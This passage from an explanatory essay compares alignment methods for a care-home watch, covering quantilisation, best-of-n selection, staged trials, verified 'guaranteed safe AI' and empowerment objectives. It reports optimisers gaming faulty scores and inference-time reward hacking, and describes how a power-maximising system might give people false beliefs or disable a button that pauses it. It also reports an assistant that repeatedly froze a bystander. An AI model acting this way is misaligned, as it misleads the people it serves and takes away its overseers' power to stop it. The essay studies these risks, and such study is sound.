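Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, studies what happens when the score can also underrate actions. If the score underrates no action by more than $c$, the guarantee worsens by $(1-q)c/q$, or $9c$ for the top 10%. Without such a limit, quantilisation has no guarantee, since ordinary behaviour may be acceptable only because unscored benefits make up for unscored harms. For example, some carers might spend time talking to residents, which makes up for the impatience of others. If the score counts only speed, the quantiliser will keep the impatient carers' behaviour and drop the conversations.

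Carey compared quantilisers with imitation and full optimisation in three computer games with faulty scores. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the optimiser learned to lean until it fell over. Quantilisers beat the optimiser in all three games. A quantiliser that kept the top 1% also clearly beat imitation in the hopping game, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only case where the theoretical guarantee applied. Imitation may therefore often be the better choice when ordinary behaviour is already good.

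Quantilisation protects against rare disasters much better than against ordinary bias. Suppose that 40 out of 100 carers would set the watch to no hints, 30 to one, 15 to two, 8 to three, 5 to four and 2 to five. If hints work 20% of the time in the simulation, the top 10% of these choices contains only settings of three to five hints. If hints really work only 10% of the time, a random choice from that top 10% gives an average loss of 6.34 nurse-minutes per episode, barely better than the optimiser's 6.64 and worse than the carers' own average of 5.42.

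MIRI also reports that quantilisers do badly in repeated games. One danger is that five separate choices, each from the top 10%, can make a particular sequence $10^5$ times as likely as it is in ordinary behaviour. Choosing a complete strategy once keeps the factor at ten, but the designers then need to know how common each complete strategy is.

A language model already assigns probabilities to its answers, and these can serve as the base distribution. *Best-of-n sampling* draws $n$ answers and returns the one with the highest score. No answer can become more than $n$ times as likely as before, so drawing ten gives the same limit on hidden costs as choosing from the top 10%. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a related limit of $\log n - (n-1)/n$ on the divergence from the original model, and warns that this limit keeps rising as $n$ grows. *Inference-Time Reward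 Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds the familiar rise and fall in true quality as selection becomes stronger. Locating the turning point requires some evidence about true quality, which is scarce.

### Showing people the options

Designers can also leave the final choice to people by showing them the Pareto set, the strategies that no other beats on every value. In the example, stakeholders would see the expected minutes that a resident spends lost and alone in each episode, and the minutes of a nurse's time:

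| Hints before calling | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, if hints work 20% of the time | 0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Nurse, if hints work 20% of the time | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Alone, if hints work 10% of the time | 0 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| Nurse, if hints work 10% of the time | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.0 |

Nobody has to supply a weight in advance. The table also shows that each extra minute spent alone saves one minute of a nurse's time if hints work 20% of the time, and half a minute if they work 10% of the time. A relative who would accept the first trade-off but not the second has learned that her answer depends on how often hints work, which nobody has checked.

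The table still relies on the formulas and the simulation, and it omits anything that nobody scored. It fits on a page because it covers only six settings and two values. With thousands of strategies and six values, somebody would have to select what people see. People may also disagree after seeing the same table, so the home needs a procedure for resolving disagreements.

### Staged trials

The sharpest disagreement in the example is about a fact, so a small trial could settle much of it. Suppose a home tries the one-hint setting for 100 hints and concludes that the success rate is 20% if at least 15 of them work, and 10% otherwise. If the residents' responses are independent, this conclusion will be wrong about 7% of the time when the true rate is 10%, and about 8% of the time when it is 20%.

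The trial adds little nurse time compared with calling a nurse at once. If hints work 10% of the time, each one adds 0.4 nurse-minutes on average, or 40 in total. If they work 20% of the time, the trial saves 10 nurse-minutes. A home that then correctly switches to five hints saves another 0.34 nurse-minutes per episode, or about 340 over the next 1,000 episodes.

Letting the watch give up to five hints per episode during the trial would produce 100 hints in about 24 episodes if the true rate is 10%, with the same average loss per hint. It would also show whether later hints work less well than early ones. But a few residents would spend longer alone before anyone knew whether this was worthwhile. Starting with one hint and allowing more only if the results are good avoids this, though it takes longer.

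Small trials often miss rare harms. If one episode in 1,000 ends in a serious accident, a trial of 100 episodes will have no such accident about 90% of the time. This is a reason to keep recording accidents after the trial ends.

The staff running a trial can also use it to revise the value model. If residents keep taking off the watch on days that scored well, a formula is probably wrong or missing. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that a system whose model of a person's preferences omits something important may keep making poor choices indefinitely. More data about the existing values would not fix this, so staff need the power to add a new value, such as company, as well as adjust the weights.

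Schicktanz's group turned to simulation because early trials can harm vulnerable people. Staged trials can still harm them, but simulation can make that less likely by ruling out the worst settings first and showing which facts are worth the risk of measuring.

### Guaranteed safe AI

A trial produces evidence from a sample, whereas a proof can cover every case that a model allows. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a family of approaches with three parts:

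- a *world model*, which describes how the system affects its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which states what effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which establishes that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The world model should cover all the effects that matter to the specification, but it can leave out the rest. Where it simplifies, it should overestimate the danger.

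The watch's specification might require that fewer than one episode in 1,000 stay undetected for more than 31 time steps. Suppose the world model only gives a lower bound of 0.2 on the chance of detection at each step while a resident is lost. The chance of 31 failures in a row is then at most $0.8^{31}$, or about 0.00099, so the designers can tell that the watch meets the specification without knowing the exact detection rate.

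But if Mr. Alois leaves the watch on his bedside table, its chance of detecting that he is lost is zero, so the calculation doesn't apply to him even though it contains no mistake. The specification can also fail, since a watch that finds every lost resident within 31 steps may still send a nurse to someone who wanted to be left alone. Critics therefore object that a proof is only as good as its world model and specification, which for an assistive system are the behaviour and value models already in doubt.

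The approach's supporters largely accept this. In *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of a British research programme built on these ideas, Ammann writes that as verification improves, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions. She replies that people can then concentrate on examining those. The programme is developing tools that help stakeholders state their requirements, search for hidden assumptions and counterexamples, and check during use whether observations fit the model. A controller can also have a monitor and a simpler backup. For instance, if the watch's hints failed much more often than expected, the controller could switch to calling a nurse at once, which doesn't depend on hints.

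This is a good reply when engineers can state the requirements precisely. Ammann cites the seL4 microkernel, the verified core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attacks by testers when running on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The reply is weaker for the watch. A monitor could detect that hints are failing, but every observation might fit the model even if the autonomy formula misrepresented what residents want. The programme funds work on how affected people can deliberate about acceptable risks and how to combine their preferences, but presents these as open challenges.

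The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs the programme, which began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA originally planned to develop specialised machine learning for producing verified systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved so fast that he expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities without this investment. ARIA cancelled that work and moved the £18 million set aside for it to mathematical tools for modelling and verification.

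Ammann published the revised thesis as programme director in May 2026. By then, the tools were fully funded, the first applications were in cybersecurity, and Dalrymple had decided to become a technical advisor, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. According to the thesis, international agreement on requiring such guarantees for powerful AI has become less likely in the time available. Medical devices and robots that work around people are among its possible later applications, so a verified care device remains a long-term prospect.

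### Increasing what a person can do

Other methods are meant to help people without a model of what they want. The system makes it easier for Mr. Alois to reach either the garden or the dining room, without guessing which one he is heading for.

The usual measure is *empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the largest possible *mutual information* between a person's actions and the states that follow, or how much the actions can determine what happens next. If Mr. Alois can reliably reach either of two rooms by turning left or right, he has one bit of empowerment. If he ends up in the wrong room 20% of the time, he has only about 0.28 bits, and if both doors are locked he has none. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis et al., 2024) approximates this quantity in larger environments and trains assistants to increase it.

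Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, use a measure based more directly on goals. If a person would reach goal $g$ with probability $V(g)$ when trying to, their power is

$$W = \log_2 \sum_g V(g)^{\zeta}.$$

With $\zeta = 2$, two goals that the person can reach with certainty give 1 bit, while four goals that they each have a 50% chance of reaching give 0 bits. The measure therefore gives more weight to how reliable the options are than to how many there are.

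It also allows for confusion, where a person with $k$ options sometimes picks the wrong one. A higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. The person then has the most power with about $(e^{\beta} - 1)/(\zeta - 1)$ options. With $\zeta = 2$, that is about six options for $\beta = 2$ and one or two for $\beta = 1$. This partly answers the worry that more choices may not help a resident who finds choices confusing.

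Heitzig and Potham combine several people's power using a formula that gives more weight to those who have little. At their recommended setting, if two people can each choose between at least two guaranteed outcomes, nothing the second person gains can make up for taking away the first person's last such choice.

Heitzig and Potham tested the objective in a small simulated grid where a locked door separated a person from the rest of the space. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. The experiment included only one simulated person, and they call for tests with real people and for independent attempts to find faults.

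### The value judgements that remain

These measures avoid guessing a person's current goal, but they still contain value judgements. Someone has to decide which goals count. If every room counts equally, opening a broom cupboard adds as much to Mr. Alois's power as opening the garden. Someone also has to choose $\zeta$, which sets how much reliability matters, a parameter for how much inequality between people matters, and a discount factor for how much power next year counts compared with power today. Heitzig and Potham list their design choices beside the reasons for them, which makes the choices easier to dispute.

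The measure also needs a behaviour model, including an estimate of how rational each person is. Heitzig and Potham's system would give someone the means to harm themselves only if it estimated that they were rational enough not to. For a resident who heads for the front door every evening, that estimate depends on whether the system uses his nurse's view of him or his son's. If it uses the son's view that he is confused, it may keep the door shut to protect his future power.

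Other effects of the objective are open to dispute. The system might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them reach their goals. It might also disable a button that would destroy it, or even one that would pause it, if it estimated that its help was valuable enough. Heitzig and Potham don't regard all such effects as clearly undesirable, since they occur only when they increase people's total power, but a resident who wants to stop the watch would probably disagree.

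### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant that increases one person's power may reduce someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested this in 400 randomly generated grids, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant that served only the user. The assistant could move boxes that blocked people's way. The researchers counted a bystander as disempowered if they had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random:

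| What the assistant could do | Disempowered when it maximised the user's empowerment | Disempowered when it inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant sometimes stood on the bystander's goal, and sometimes left the bystander trapped in a corner because opening it would not have helped the user. When the goal-inferring assistant could freeze the bystander, it did so repeatedly. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment objective was safer here, probably because it was already calculated as if the bystander moved at random.

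These grids were only five squares wide, with simple simulated people, so the percentages can't be applied to a nursing home. The percentages also measure how often bystanders lost any empowerment, not how much they lost. But the cause is common elsewhere, because people share limited space and resources, as Mrs. Berg and the other residents share a nurse.

Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 grids where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user reached fewer goals. The researchers gave both people equal weight and say there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise. They add that with several bystanders, the assistant would need information about which actions each can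 take, which may be unrealistic. In the home, this would include which residents can follow a hint, use a call button or open a door unaided.
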